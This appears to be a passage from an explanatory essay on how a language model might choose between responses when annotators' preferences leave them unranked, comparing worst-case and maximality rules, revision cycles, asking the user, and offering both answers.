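Instead of relying on the reference model, engineers could choose the response with the highest worst-case score across the set of reward functions. But preference labels determine only differences between scores, so engineers have to pick a zero point for each function, which can change the result. If they set A to 0 under both questions, B scores 0.62 and −0.20, and the rule picks A because B's worst score is below 0. If they set B to 0, A scores −0.62 and 0.20, and the rule picks B.

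A rule that picks the response with the smaller worst-case shortfall avoids this. A trails B by at most 0.62 and B trails A by at most 0.20, so the rule picks B wherever the zero points lie. The choice still depends on how strongly each question pushes people. If a harsher version of "discard" lowered B's share to 30%, B could trail by up to 0.85 and the rule would pick A.

Another option is to allow any response that no other response beats. Benavoli and colleagues give two versions of this rule. The first keeps every response that no alternative beats on all scales, and the second keeps only responses that are best on at least one scale. Suppose we add a third response to the table with A and B, and it scores 1.8 on both information and warmth. Neither A nor B beats it on both scales, so the first version keeps it. The second version excludes it because it isn't best on either scale, so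 users could see this compromise only under the first version.

Either version can go wrong when a model revises its answer. Starting from A+, it may switch to B because the two are unranked, and then to A because B and A are also unranked. Each step is permissible, but the user ends up with A, which everyone agrees is worse than A+. To prevent this, the model must keep a record of the drafts it has considered, and its final answer must not rank below any of them.

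The model could also ask the user, who knows whether she wants financial facts or emotional support. Asking works best when annotators couldn't choose because they lacked information that the user has. When the considerations really conflict, the user may have to construct a preference too, and her answer may depend on whether the model first mentions money or her parent.

Questions also take up her time, so the model has to recognise when it needs to ask. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on partial orders of 100 items. The models sometimes answered that the order of two items was undetermined when it followed from a chain of given preferences. A model with this weakness would ask about pairs that its training data had already settled.

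Finally, the model could give both responses. The user who may leave her job could read the legal points and the warm advice, and would lose little except time. But the order may affect which one she follows, and annotators have not judged the combination. They might find that the financial details make the sympathy seem insincere. Giving both is also impossible when the model has to act, since an assistant that manages someone's email can't both send a resignation letter and hold it back.
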